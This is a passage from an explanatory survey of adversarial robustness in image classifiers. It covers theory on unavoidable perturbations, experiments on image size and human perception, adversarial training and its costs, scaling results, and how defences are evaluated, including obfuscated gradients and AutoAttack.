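This does not contradict the impossibility theorems, since tightly packed classes have a huge U. It also proves only that the classifier exists and gives no method for finding it. Whether photographs meet the second condition is unknown. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), an early attempt to check the theory against real datasets, presents a way to estimate concentration from samples and concludes that concentration is "not the sole reason" existing classifiers are vulnerable.

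### What happens when the pictures get larger

Comparing MNIST with ImageNet doesn't isolate the effect of dimension, because the images differ in so many other ways. Shafahi and colleagues instead enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that if the blocks are b pixels wide, the ℓ2 distance within which adversarial examples are unavoidable grows by exactly a factor of b. The image's ℓ2 norm grows by the same factor, so the relative distance is unchanged. Ordinarily trained networks became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, but adversarially trained ones behaved as the theorem predicts, so the extra vulnerability came from the training. Shafahi and colleagues also compared 56 by 56 pixel digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the same number of values. The photographs were far easier to attack, which the researchers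 attribute to their greater variety.

In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead shrank large pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, which kept the content but lost fine detail. They trained networks to name vegetable seeds, name dishes of food, or identify which of ten AI image generators had made a picture. They used four network designs and four treatments: ordinary training, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input, and removal of noise from it. The combinations gave 192 networks. For each one, they measured the change needed to fool it on 90 per cent of the images it had classified correctly.

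They report the mean squared change per value, which fell by a factor of about 6 to more than 20 as the pictures grew from 64 to 400 pixels a side. The table converts their figures for the most robust network at each size into two more familiar measures.

| Task | Typical change per value, in brightness steps, 64 → 400 pixels | ℓ2 length of the change, 64 → 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 → 1.7 | 2.9 → 4.6 |
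| Food | 4.5 → 1.9 | 2.0 → 5.2 |
| AI image generators | 2.1 → 0.4 | 0.9 → 1.2 |

Larger pictures were easier to attack in that each value had to change less, but the total length of the change went up. The 400-pixel pictures have 39 times as many values. If the number of pixels made no difference, as with the enlarged digits, the length would have grown by a factor of 6.25. If the images were spread evenly over the cube, it would have stayed about the same. The measured growth was between these, at a factor of 1.3 to 2.7.

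The impossibility theorems cannot explain this trend, because the images do not meet their assumptions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues drew the smallest box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its images vary most, and estimated its volume. For the seeds, the average side of the box was about 0.45 of the brightness range for 32-pixel pictures and 0.05 for 96-pixel ones. The volumes are rough estimates, because the researchers had to add dozens of altered copies of every picture to get enough data, but they are small enough to make the theorem's guarantee meaningless.

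Targeted attacks became easier too. At 400 pixels, forcing a particular wrong label took 2.3 to 3.9 times the mean squared change of an untargeted attack, averaged over the possible labels. The researchers prove that the extra change needed becomes negligible as the number of dimensions grows, but the proof relies on the same doubtful assumption about how images are distributed.

The experiment does not show whether the geometry, the images or the networks cause the trend. The number of training images stayed the same as image size increased, so the larger networks had many more input directions that the training data did not constrain. If these directions caused the trend, that would fit the evidence about off-manifold directions, but the experiment did not test this.

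### A robust classifier that nobody can find

Even if a robust classifier exists, finding it may take too long. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn list four possible reasons for the vulnerability of known classifiers:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Finding one takes too much training data.
3. The data are sufficient, but the computation is not feasible.
4. Nobody has found the right method yet.

There is theoretical evidence against the idea that learning a robust classifier takes too many training examples. If a known set of candidates contains a robust classifier, the number of examples needed to find it grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Even an exponentially large set therefore requires a manageable number of examples, provided someone can check all the candidates.

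For the third reason, they constructed a task in which two classes of points look like the same normal distribution in almost every direction. In a few hidden directions the classes are well separated, but many of their averages still match those of a normal distribution. A learner that works from averages over the data, as gradient descent does, needs an exponential number of measurements to find these directions. The input also includes one extra number that reveals the label. An ordinary learner does well by relying on this number, much as it can by relying on non-robust features in photographs, but an attacker can defeat the learner by changing the number slightly.

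This proof does not cover every possible learning method. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, removed that restriction by using a pseudorandom generator, a cryptographic tool that stretches a short random string of bits into a longer one that looks random. In their simplest task, one class contains truly random strings of n bits and the other contains n-bit strings generated from n/2 random bits. The generator can make at most 2ⁿᐟ² of the 2ⁿ possible strings, which for n = 100 is fewer than one in a thousand trillion. A random string is therefore almost always far from all of them, so a robust classifier exists that tolerates changes comparable in size to the strings themselves. But no efficient program can tell the classes apart if the generator is secure.

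They then used a generator with a secret key made from two large prime numbers. Anyone who knows the key can classify the strings quickly and robustly. Assuming a standard problem in cryptography is hard, any efficient learner without the key will do little better than guessing on at least one version of the task. As before, adding a number that gives away the label makes the task easy to learn if robustness isn't required.

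Computational hardness can also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) describes a task with a classifier that has many adversarial examples, but an attacker with limited computing power will rarely find them.

The proofs establish that the third reason is possible, but all these tasks were built to be hard, and nothing in the proofs shows that recognising a cat resembles breaking a cipher. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) adds the possibility that a robust classifier exists but is too slow to run, while fast but fragile ones are available. If people see robustly, that possibility does not apply to photographs, because a brain recognises them in a fraction of a second.

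### People as the test case

Theorems that hold for every classifier also apply to people, since a person who names the animal in a photograph is classifying it. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn cite human vision as evidence that robust classification is possible, as do Pal and colleagues. Fawzi and colleagues argue that either small changes can fool people too, or no smooth generator with many input numbers can describe natural images.

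Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples made for networks also fool people, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They optimised each change against ten networks at once, after giving the networks a first layer that imitates how the eye blurs a picture away from the centre of vision. The ℓ∞ budget was 32/255, eight times the usual ImageNet budget and large enough to notice. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns, and chose between two labels, such as cat and dog.

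Any noise makes a picture harder to recognise, so the experiment also included pictures with the same change added upside down. Accuracy was lower with the real attack than with the flipped one for 22 of 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 16 of 24 who judged spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 who judged broccoli and cabbage. In another condition neither label was correct. For example, a session about cats and dogs included an aeroplane altered to look like a dog to the networks. With a budget of 40/255, people in all three groups chose the label the attack aimed at significantly more than half the time.

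The attack therefore pushed people's answers in a particular direction, but for about a third of them it was no more harmful than its flipped version. People with unlimited time generally still saw the original object. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the brain's feedback connections, which need time to work, may make people more robust. They also suggest that people may be just as vulnerable, but to attacks that researchers cannot find using these networks.

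Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, got much larger effects on people by attacking adversarially trained networks instead of ordinary ones. They changed pictures with 150,528 values by an ℓ2 length of up to 30, a range in which random changes hardly affect people. Online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine kinds of animal. At a length of 30, about 90 per cent of their answers no longer matched the original animal. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people chose it 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. Changes of the same length made with an ordinary network had almost no effect, and neither did blending in a photograph of the target animal. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

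A change of length 30 is small compared with the distance of about 158 between two random images of that size, but large for an attack on a network. It changes each value by about 20 brightness steps on average, and it is five times as long as the largest change that an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows. The participants' answers are also hard to call errors, because if nine people in ten no longer see a dog, the picture may no longer show one. People and adversarially trained networks seem to have learned some of the same features, and these experiments changed those features in the pictures.

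*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) reports that different people give different answers when shown images generated on a network's boundaries between categories, so people disagree about some of the images that leave networks undecided.

Human vision is good but inconclusive evidence against the claim that tiny changes must fool every classifier. Nobody can calculate the input gradient of a person's brain, so every attack on people has been designed against networks. Many networks also look robust to attacks designed against other networks but fail once an attacker can use the target network's gradients. Certified networks are stronger evidence because their robustness is proved, though only for small changes and some images.

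## How much does training on adversarial inputs help, and what does it cost?

Most of the networks that hold up against white-box attacks got their robustness from adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on normal pictures small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the average loss small after an attacker has changed every picture as harmfully as the budget allows:

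min over θ of the average, over pictures x with labels y, of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where no entry of the change δ may exceed ε. The attacker controls the maximum inside the brackets, and the trainer controls the minimum outside them.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) describe the usual training recipe for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. One training step goes as follows.

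1. Take a batch of labelled pictures, typically 1,024 or 2,048.
2. Run ten rounds of projected gradient ascent on each picture, with a step of 2/255.
3. Hold the altered pictures fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights a little in the direction that lowers it.

The search for adversarial inputs has to start again with each batch because the network has changed slightly. An ordinary training step runs each picture forwards and backwards through the network once, while an adversarial training step does so eleven times. The attack rounds take somewhat less computation because they skip the gradients for the weights, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the whole step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

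Step 3 treats δ as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which δ is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the search in step 2 has found the true maximum. The search usually doesn't find it, so the method depends on the search coming close to it.

### Training against a single step

Szegedy and colleagues mixed adversarial examples into training, but each example took a slow optimisation to make. Goodfellow and colleagues made the idea practical with the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one extra gradient. In their training, half of the loss came from the normal picture and half from its altered copy. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, this cut a maxout network's error under the one-step attack from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. When the adversarially trained network was wrong, it was still 81.4 per cent confident on average.

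The training also reduced the error on normal digits, from 0.94 per cent for the original network to an average of 0.78 per cent. But Goodfellow and colleagues had to enlarge the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer to achieve this.

The one-step results turned out to be misleading. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained networks on ImageNet in a similar way and got robustness to one-step attacks. Some of these networks did better on adversarial pictures than on normal ones, because the attack uses the correct label to compute its gradient and the networks had learned to detect traces of that label in the change the attack adds. Kurakin and colleagues named this label leaking.

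A network can also learn to defeat the one-step search without becoming robust. A single full-sized step moves nearly every value by exactly ε, so it lands at a corner of the allowed region. The network can learn to classify those corners correctly, and training can distort the loss so that the gradient at the original picture points to a corner that causes no error. The network still makes errors elsewhere in the region, and a search that takes small steps finds them. Researchers call this collapse in robustness catastrophic overfitting.

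*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave 61.58 per cent robust accuracy under AutoAttack with a training budget of 4/255, but 0.00 per cent with a budget of 8/255. Clean accuracy at 8/255 was still 84.89 per cent, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the failure. Modified versions of the method reached 36 to 42 per cent robust accuracy at 8/255, but one of them fell to zero at 10/255.

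Mądry and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the attack used in training has to come close to the true maximum of the loss. They found that separate searches end at similar loss values, which gave them some reason to think that projected gradient ascent comes close enough. Their best CIFAR-10 network, trained with 7 rounds of the attack per training step, classified about 46 per cent of test pictures correctly under a 20-round attack.

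Researchers are still looking for training methods that need less computation, because the search for adversarial inputs uses so much that it limits what else they can do. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in half of its runs. With a guard against the collapse, all four runs avoided it, and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45 per cent on a small network, ResNet-18. Only a multi-step method did better in that comparison, and it needs several times as much computation.

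### The best networks so far

Bunzel compares 186 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table gives results for the most robust network in each category, in per cent. The last column gives the average loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, across all the robust networks for which an ordinary network of identical design is available.

| Images and budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary network | Average loss, same design |
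|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.28 | 93.6 | 99.50 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 87.28 | 95.51 | 99.50 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44.78 | 75.13 | 96.08 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.12 | 78.80 | 91.00 | 8.5 |

CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 categories instead of ten. On CIFAR-10, losing 5.9 points of accuracy means making about 13 times as many mistakes on normal pictures. The best ordinary networks may differ from the robust ones in design and training data, so the last column is the fairer measure of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy.

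All four leading networks use *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), a step applied after adversarial training. It freezes the weights, measures the mean and standard deviation of each channel (a group of activations that share the same small set of weights), and replaces any activation within a chosen number of standard deviations of its channel's mean with that mean. Values near the mean are common and carry little information, so this hardly changes clean accuracy, but an attacker can no longer use small movements around the mean. On CIFAR-10 it raised the record from 73.71 to 75.28 per cent. The replaced values also give the attacker a gradient of zero, so part of the gain could come from making errors harder to find rather than removing them.

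Bunzel's list has nothing newer than 2024, and other work has achieved better results in some respects. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained a transformer to 74.97 per cent robust and 95.76 per cent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. It is slightly less robust than the record holder but makes only about two thirds as many errors on clean images. On ImageNet, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reached 71.0 per cent robust and 83.9 per cent clean accuracy, well above the 62.12 and 78.80 per cent in the table.

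A higher CIFAR-10 figure appeared in September 2026, from a network with no adversarial training. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) built a network from units that behave like coupled oscillators, each pulling its neighbours towards agreement. The network starts each run from random states, so an attacker has to average the gradient over many runs. Under an attack that averaged over 20 runs, robust accuracy was 76.63 per cent and clean accuracy 86.81 per cent. But adversarial examples made for an ordinary ResNet-50 lowered the network's accuracy to 70.59 per cent. An attacker with full access to the network can also use those examples, so its true robust accuracy is at most 70.59 per cent. Changing the oscillators from two dimensions to four raised clean accuracy to 92 per cent but left almost no robustness, and Habibi and colleagues have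 no theory that predicts which settings will work.

### More examples

Robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning. Suppose two classes differ in 10,000 measurements. Each measurement averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 5, and the learner does not know which class has the +1 for any given measurement. A classifier that computes a weighted sum, using the 10,000 values of a single labelled example as the weights, is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Each weight contains a large random error, but these errors mostly cancel on a new point.

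An attacker who can move each measurement by 0.5 can make those errors add up instead of cancelling, which fools this classifier on nearly every point. Using the average of ten labelled examples as the weights makes the errors smaller, and the classifier then labels over 99 per cent of points correctly under the same attack.

Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that some problems of this kind have such a gap whatever the learning method. As the number of measurements d grows, one training example is still enough for clean accuracy, but the number needed for robust accuracy grows roughly with √d. This agrees with the earlier argument that robust learning does not require an impossible amount of data, since √d is only about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture. But 55 times as many labelled photographs can still be more than anyone has. The theorem is about normally distributed points, so it shows that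 a gap can exist but not how large it is for photographs.

Experiments on photographs show that adversarial training benefits greatly from more data. Wu and colleagues trained the same transformer on CIFAR-10's training pictures and on mixtures with up to 50 million pictures from an image generator. With the original pictures alone, it reached 77.2 per cent clean accuracy and 56.9 per cent under a 40-round attack. With nine generated pictures for every original one, it reached 94.4 and 73.8 per cent. Clean and robust accuracy rose together, so much of the apparent trade-off between them in small experiments comes from a shortage of data.

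### More weights

Bubeck and Sellke argued in 2021 that a robust network also needs many more weights than an ordinary one. Their argument again uses concentration of measure. With inputs scaled to a length of 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it runs as follows.

1. Let L be the steepest slope of a function. In d dimensions, a function with a small L takes nearly the same value at almost every random input. The chance that it differs noticeably from its average at one input is about e^(−d/L²).
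2. If the labels of n training examples contain some noise, a function that fits them has to differ from its average at many of the n inputs. For a function fixed in advance, the chance of this is about e^(−nd/L²).
3. A network with p weights can represent only about eᵖ functions that differ meaningfully from one another.
4. One of those functions can therefore fit the examples only if p is at least about nd/L².

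Rearranged, this gives

L ≥ √(nd/p)

A network needs only about n weights to fit n examples, but it needs about nd, where d is the number of input dimensions, to fit them so that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. A network with fewer weights must have places where its output changes sharply, and it is easy to attack there.

If d counts every input value, nd is about 154 million for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, which is within the range of parameter counts for the largest networks trained on it. But d should count only the dimensions in which the pictures vary. Haldar and colleagues' highest estimate for CIFAR-10 is 32, which reduces nd to 1.6 million, so the theorem gives little guidance on the size of a real network.

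The experiments fit the theorem loosely. Wang and colleagues found that roughly doubling a transformer's weights made it only 0.2 points more robust when they trained it on ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures, but 2.2 points more robust when they used ten times as many. Bartoldson and colleagues found that with good data, the best number of weights and the best number of pictures grow at about the same rate, as the formula suggests. But ordinary language models follow a similar rule, so the pattern is not specific to robustness.

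### Fewer right answers on normal pictures

Robustness conflicts with clean accuracy because some useful patterns are fragile. In the earlier problem with two measurements, the first is strong but noisy and the second is precise but faint, averaging only ±0.1. The most accurate classifier uses both and is right 98.7 per cent of the time, but only about 8 per cent if an attacker can move each measurement by 0.2. A classifier that uses only the first is right 84 per cent of the time, and 79 per cent under attack. More data or more weights would not remove the conflict, because the attacker can completely reverse the second measurement and a robust classifier therefore has to ignore it.

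Tsipras and colleagues analysed a similar problem in 2018 and, in Bunzel's summary, showed that the trade-off is inherent rather than a result of poor training. Their analysis establishes that it can be inherent in a problem, but human vision suggests that it mostly isn't in recognising photographs.

Pang and colleagues replied in 2022 that the conflict comes partly from the usual definition of robustness, which requires the same answer everywhere within the budget, even near a true boundary between classes, where the right confidence changes from one picture to the next. *Generalist++* (2025) tried to reduce the conflict by changing the training. Compared with standard adversarial training, it raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 64.02 to 65.48 per cent and its robust accuracy by 0.92 points. In Bunzel's ℓ∞ list for CIFAR-10, the smallest loss against the best ordinary network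 is 4.27 points, for a system that mixes the answers of a robust classifier and an ordinary one.

Trainers can also choose how much accuracy to give up for robustness. TRADES, a widely used loss function, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for how far the network's outputs move under attack, multiplied by a weight β. In Wu and colleagues' tests, raising β from 3 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 94.35 to 93.07 per cent. Robust accuracy also fell, from 71.31 to 70.69 per cent, so a larger β does not always make a network more robust.

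So far, training has narrowed the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary networks without closing it. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.6 per cent for those published in 2019 to 77.4 per cent for those published in 2024. Of the 184 robust networks that Bunzel matched with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, only two had higher clean accuracy, each by 0.4 percentage points.

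### What larger networks and datasets have bought

Wang and colleagues cut the computation needed for adversarial training by a factor of about 20, and used the savings to train at a larger scale. They trained for a long first stage on shrunken images with one- or two-step attacks, then briefly on full-sized images with three-step attacks. Using one-step instead of three-step attacks in the first stage did not lower robust accuracy, which was 52.5 per cent in both cases after the three-step second stage.

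The table shows how accuracy on ImageNet under a 20-round attack grew with scale. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H are transformers of increasing size. LAION-400M and DataComp-1B are collections of about 400 million and 1.3 billion captioned pictures from the web.

| Network | Pictures added to ImageNet | Computation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | none | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
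| ViT-L | none | 3.4 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-L | 13 million, same training length | 3.4 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | 13 million, longer training | 6.8 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

The second and third rows differ only in the variety of pictures, so new pictures help even when the amount of training stays the same. The record of 71.0 per cent came from a still larger transformer with a billion weights. It took about 12 times as much computation as the previous best network, and Wang and colleagues saw no sign of an upper limit.

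Bartoldson and colleagues did find one on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated pictures, and fitted the loss under attack with

L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

where N is the number of weights, D the number of pictures, and A, B, E, a and b are constants. Two of these, B and E, also depend on the quality of the generated pictures. E is the loss that remains however large the network and dataset become. Even with perfect pictures, it corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90 per cent. Their own best network, trained on 500 million pictures, reached 73.71 per cent and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They estimate that reaching 90 per cent would take about 10³⁰, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024.

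To find out why there should be a ceiling, three of the researchers and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled that network. They judged that 727 of them no longer showed the labelled object clearly, and in 39 per cent of those, most of the researchers chose the same wrong label as the network. If people got the other 7,371 pictures right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46 per cent, close to the predicted ceiling.

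Researchers chose the 8/255 budget to leave the subject of a picture unchanged, but attacks on a robust network can change it. Without the 727 doubtful pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent, and people's accuracy rises to 96.46 per cent. The doubtful pictures account for only about a quarter of the network's failures. The human panel was small and perhaps unrepresentative, since it consisted of three members of the research team.

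### Changes the network did not train on

A network that withstands one kind of change can be weak against another. Besides the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets, testers use an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of the sizes of all the changes. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 75 can turn 75 of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet picture from darkest to brightest. Wang and colleagues compared networks trained only on ℓ∞ attacks. The table gives the networks' robust accuracy, in per cent.

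| Network | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobArch-L | 48.9 | 39.5 | 14.7 |
| Swin-B | 56.2 | 47.9 | 23.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L with a modified first stage | 59.4 | 56.2 | 33.8 |
| Wang and colleagues' largest | 71.0 | 70.4 | 46.7 |

A weighted sum shows why protection against ℓ∞ attacks does not carry over to ℓ1 attacks. An ℓ∞ attacker can change the total by the budget times the sum of the weights' absolute values, while an ℓ1 attacker can put the whole change on the input with the largest weight and shift the total by the budget times that weight's absolute value. A classifier with a single weight of 1 and one with a hundred weights of 0.01 are equally exposed to the ℓ∞ attacker, but the first is a hundred times more exposed to the ℓ1 attacker. Training against ℓ∞ changes does not discourage the single large weight. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that for logistic regression,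 this training resembles a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which tends to leave a few large weights and many near zero.

Larger networks and design changes can both narrow the gap between robustness to the attacks used in training and robustness to other attacks. Wang and colleagues' largest network was almost as accurate under ℓ2 attacks as under ℓ∞ attacks, but 24 points less accurate under ℓ1 attacks. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* reports that small changes to a network's first layers improved its resistance to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks even more than to the ℓ∞ attacks used in training.

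Networks are less robust when an attacker can choose among many kinds of change. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. In the worst case across attacks, the networks did worse than random guessing.

Attacks with no size limit raise the same difficulty. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models, most of them without adversarial training, on changes such as coloured geometric patterns laid over a photograph. Having ten times as many weights was associated with a 13.4-point lower attack success rate, and having ten times as many training pictures with a 3.2-point lower one, although the larger models also tended to have more data. When Zimmerli and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 on photographs covered with these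 patterns, it learned to handle new shapes but not new colours. Six people shown photographs under one of the most damaging patterns named the object correctly more than 93 per cent of the time, even at the pattern's highest opacity.

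## How can anyone tell whether a defence works?

The robust accuracies reported for adversarially trained networks are only upper bounds, because an attack can miss adversarial examples within the perturbation budget. If brightness values are whole numbers from 0 to 255 and each can change by up to 8, a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17³⁰⁷² (about 10³⁷⁸⁰) altered versions, of which a 1,000-step search tests 1,000.

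*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that an attacker only has to find one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method can. A single adversarial example shows that the network is not robust on that picture. A failed search is evidence of robustness only if it would probably have succeeded against a fragile network. The person running the search is often the defence's designer, who hopes it will fail.

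### Three rounds of broken defences

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods from seven papers for detecting and rejecting adversarial examples. One method, which added an eleventh class for adversarial examples to an MNIST network, caught 98.5 per cent of the attacks made for the original network. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the modified network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 length of the change to the input rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

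Another method used a separate detector, whose output D is positive when it raises the alarm. Carlini and Wagner joined the classifier and detector into one function with an extra score,

(D + 1) · (the classifier's highest score)

which beats the other scores when D is above zero. Fooling both networks then became an ordinary attack on one function, and it again succeeded every time. Against attackers who knew how they worked, five of the ten methods gave no extra robustness, three gave slightly more, and two helped only on simple images.

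Athalye and colleagues examined every defence accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine made the input gradient useless to an attacker. New attacks cut the accuracy of six of these to between 0 and 9 per cent and partially broke the seventh. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training.

By 2020 nearly all designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Even so, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented all 13 defences they examined, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of an undefended network. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the 13 are not a random sample, but they reported every one they chose. Their attacks needed no new techniques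 and were simpler than the ones the designers had tried.

### How a defence hides its gradient

Most attacks follow the input gradient, so a defence can stop them by making the gradient useless without fixing the network's errors. Suppose a network gives three classes scores of 4, 2 and 0, and its designer multiplies every score by 100. The network's answer to every picture stays the same, so every adversarial example still works. But the softmax now gives the second class a confidence of about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a sum over the classes, with the gradient of each class's score multiplied by the gap between that class's confidence and its label of 1 or 0. All these gaps are now zero, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient ascent never leaves its starting point.

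A weak attack can make a network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked a CIFAR-10 network that had 81.30 per cent accuracy on clean images. An attack using the cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy to 79.67 per cent, while one using a loss that ignores the scale of the network's output scores reduced it to 41.16 per cent. The network's designers had used a better test than the cross-entropy attack and reported 43.17 per cent.

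Athalye and colleagues describe three ways in which a defence's design can spoil the gradient, and an answer to each.

Some defences include a step that has no useful gradient, such as rounding every brightness value to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to a value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, but a change of 8/255 can still push a value over a rounding threshold. The attacker runs the picture through the rounding as usual, then calculates the gradient as if rounding had left the picture unchanged. These gradients are slightly wrong, but they are good enough over many steps.

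Other defences add randomness, such as resizing the picture by a random amount before classifying it. The gradient from one run may not help on the next, but an attacker can average the gradients from many runs to estimate the gradient of the model's average output.

A third kind of defence runs a long computation before classifying, such as a search for the closest picture on an estimated data manifold. Gradients can vanish or explode when calculated back through hundreds of steps. An attacker can avoid calculating gradients through this computation by searching only among pictures that it would leave unchanged.

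Hidden gradients leave traces, and Athalye and colleagues list five:

- a single-step attack does better than one with many steps
- an attack without access to the network does better than a white-box one
- an attack with no limit on the change does not succeed every time
- random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed
- a larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate

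These signs are still useful. In 2026, adversarial examples made for an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled Habibi and colleagues' network of coupled oscillators more often than a white-box attack did. This suggests that the white-box attack missed some of the network's errors.

### Other ways a test can mislead

The attacker's objective can also be wrong. Suppose an attacker must fool a classifier and avoid a detector, and maximises the sum of the margins by which an input does each. An input with margins of +10 and −3 beats one with margins of +1 and +1, although only the second avoids the detector. Even a perfect optimiser would then return a failed attack. Maximising the smaller margin instead would avoid this. Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of fault in several of the original tests.

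Some designers have tested a new defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting the attack to the new defence. Others have combined their defence with adversarial training and ended up with a network less robust than adversarial training alone would have produced. This can happen when the defence stops the attack used in training from finding adversarial examples, so the network never learns to resist them.

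An attacker can evade many detectors by choosing a normal picture of another class and changing the input until the network's activations in an inner layer match that picture's. A detector that uses those activations then gets values close to those of a normal picture.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove the designer's choices from the test. It runs four attacks with the same settings on every network.

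Two are versions of projected gradient ascent that choose their own step size. They start with a step of twice the budget and check progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, they halve the step and resume from the best picture so far. One follows the cross-entropy loss. The other follows the difference of logits ratio, which in its basic form is

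−(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z_y is the score of the correct class, z_other the highest score among the wrong classes, and z₁ and z₃ the highest and third-highest scores overall. For scores of 4, 2 and 0, with the first class correct, this is −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves it at −0.5, so rescaling cannot hide the gradient. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant, which it runs against the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.

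The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that moves a picture across the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes and keeps those that bring the picture closer to being misclassified. A picture counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks whose answers involve no randomness. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported. The drop was more than 10 points in 13 cases, including an MNIST defence that fell from a reported 64.25 per cent to zero. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of that from a test with 180 restarts, which needed much more computation.

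No single attack in AutoAttack would have been enough. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 89.48 per cent under the cross-entropy attack and zero under the other gradient attack. Another defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so that a small change to the picture makes the output jump. Its reported accuracy was 52.4 per cent, which AutoAttack cut to 18.5. Of the individual attacks, FAB failed on every picture, the better of the two gradient attacks left 32.34 per cent, and Square Attack left 20.44 per cent.

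Because everyone runs the same test, results from different laboratories can now be compared. *RobustBench* ranks networks by this test, and its leaderboard covered more than 120 defences by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences they studied. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack only as the minimum test for a new defence. A low AutoAttack score disproves a claim of robustness, but a high score only shows that four fixed attacks failed. A designer who tries many versions of a defence and keeps the one with the best score may also be selecting for whatever makes AutoAttack fail, which is another example of the optimiser's curse.

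### Are the attacks themselves reliable?

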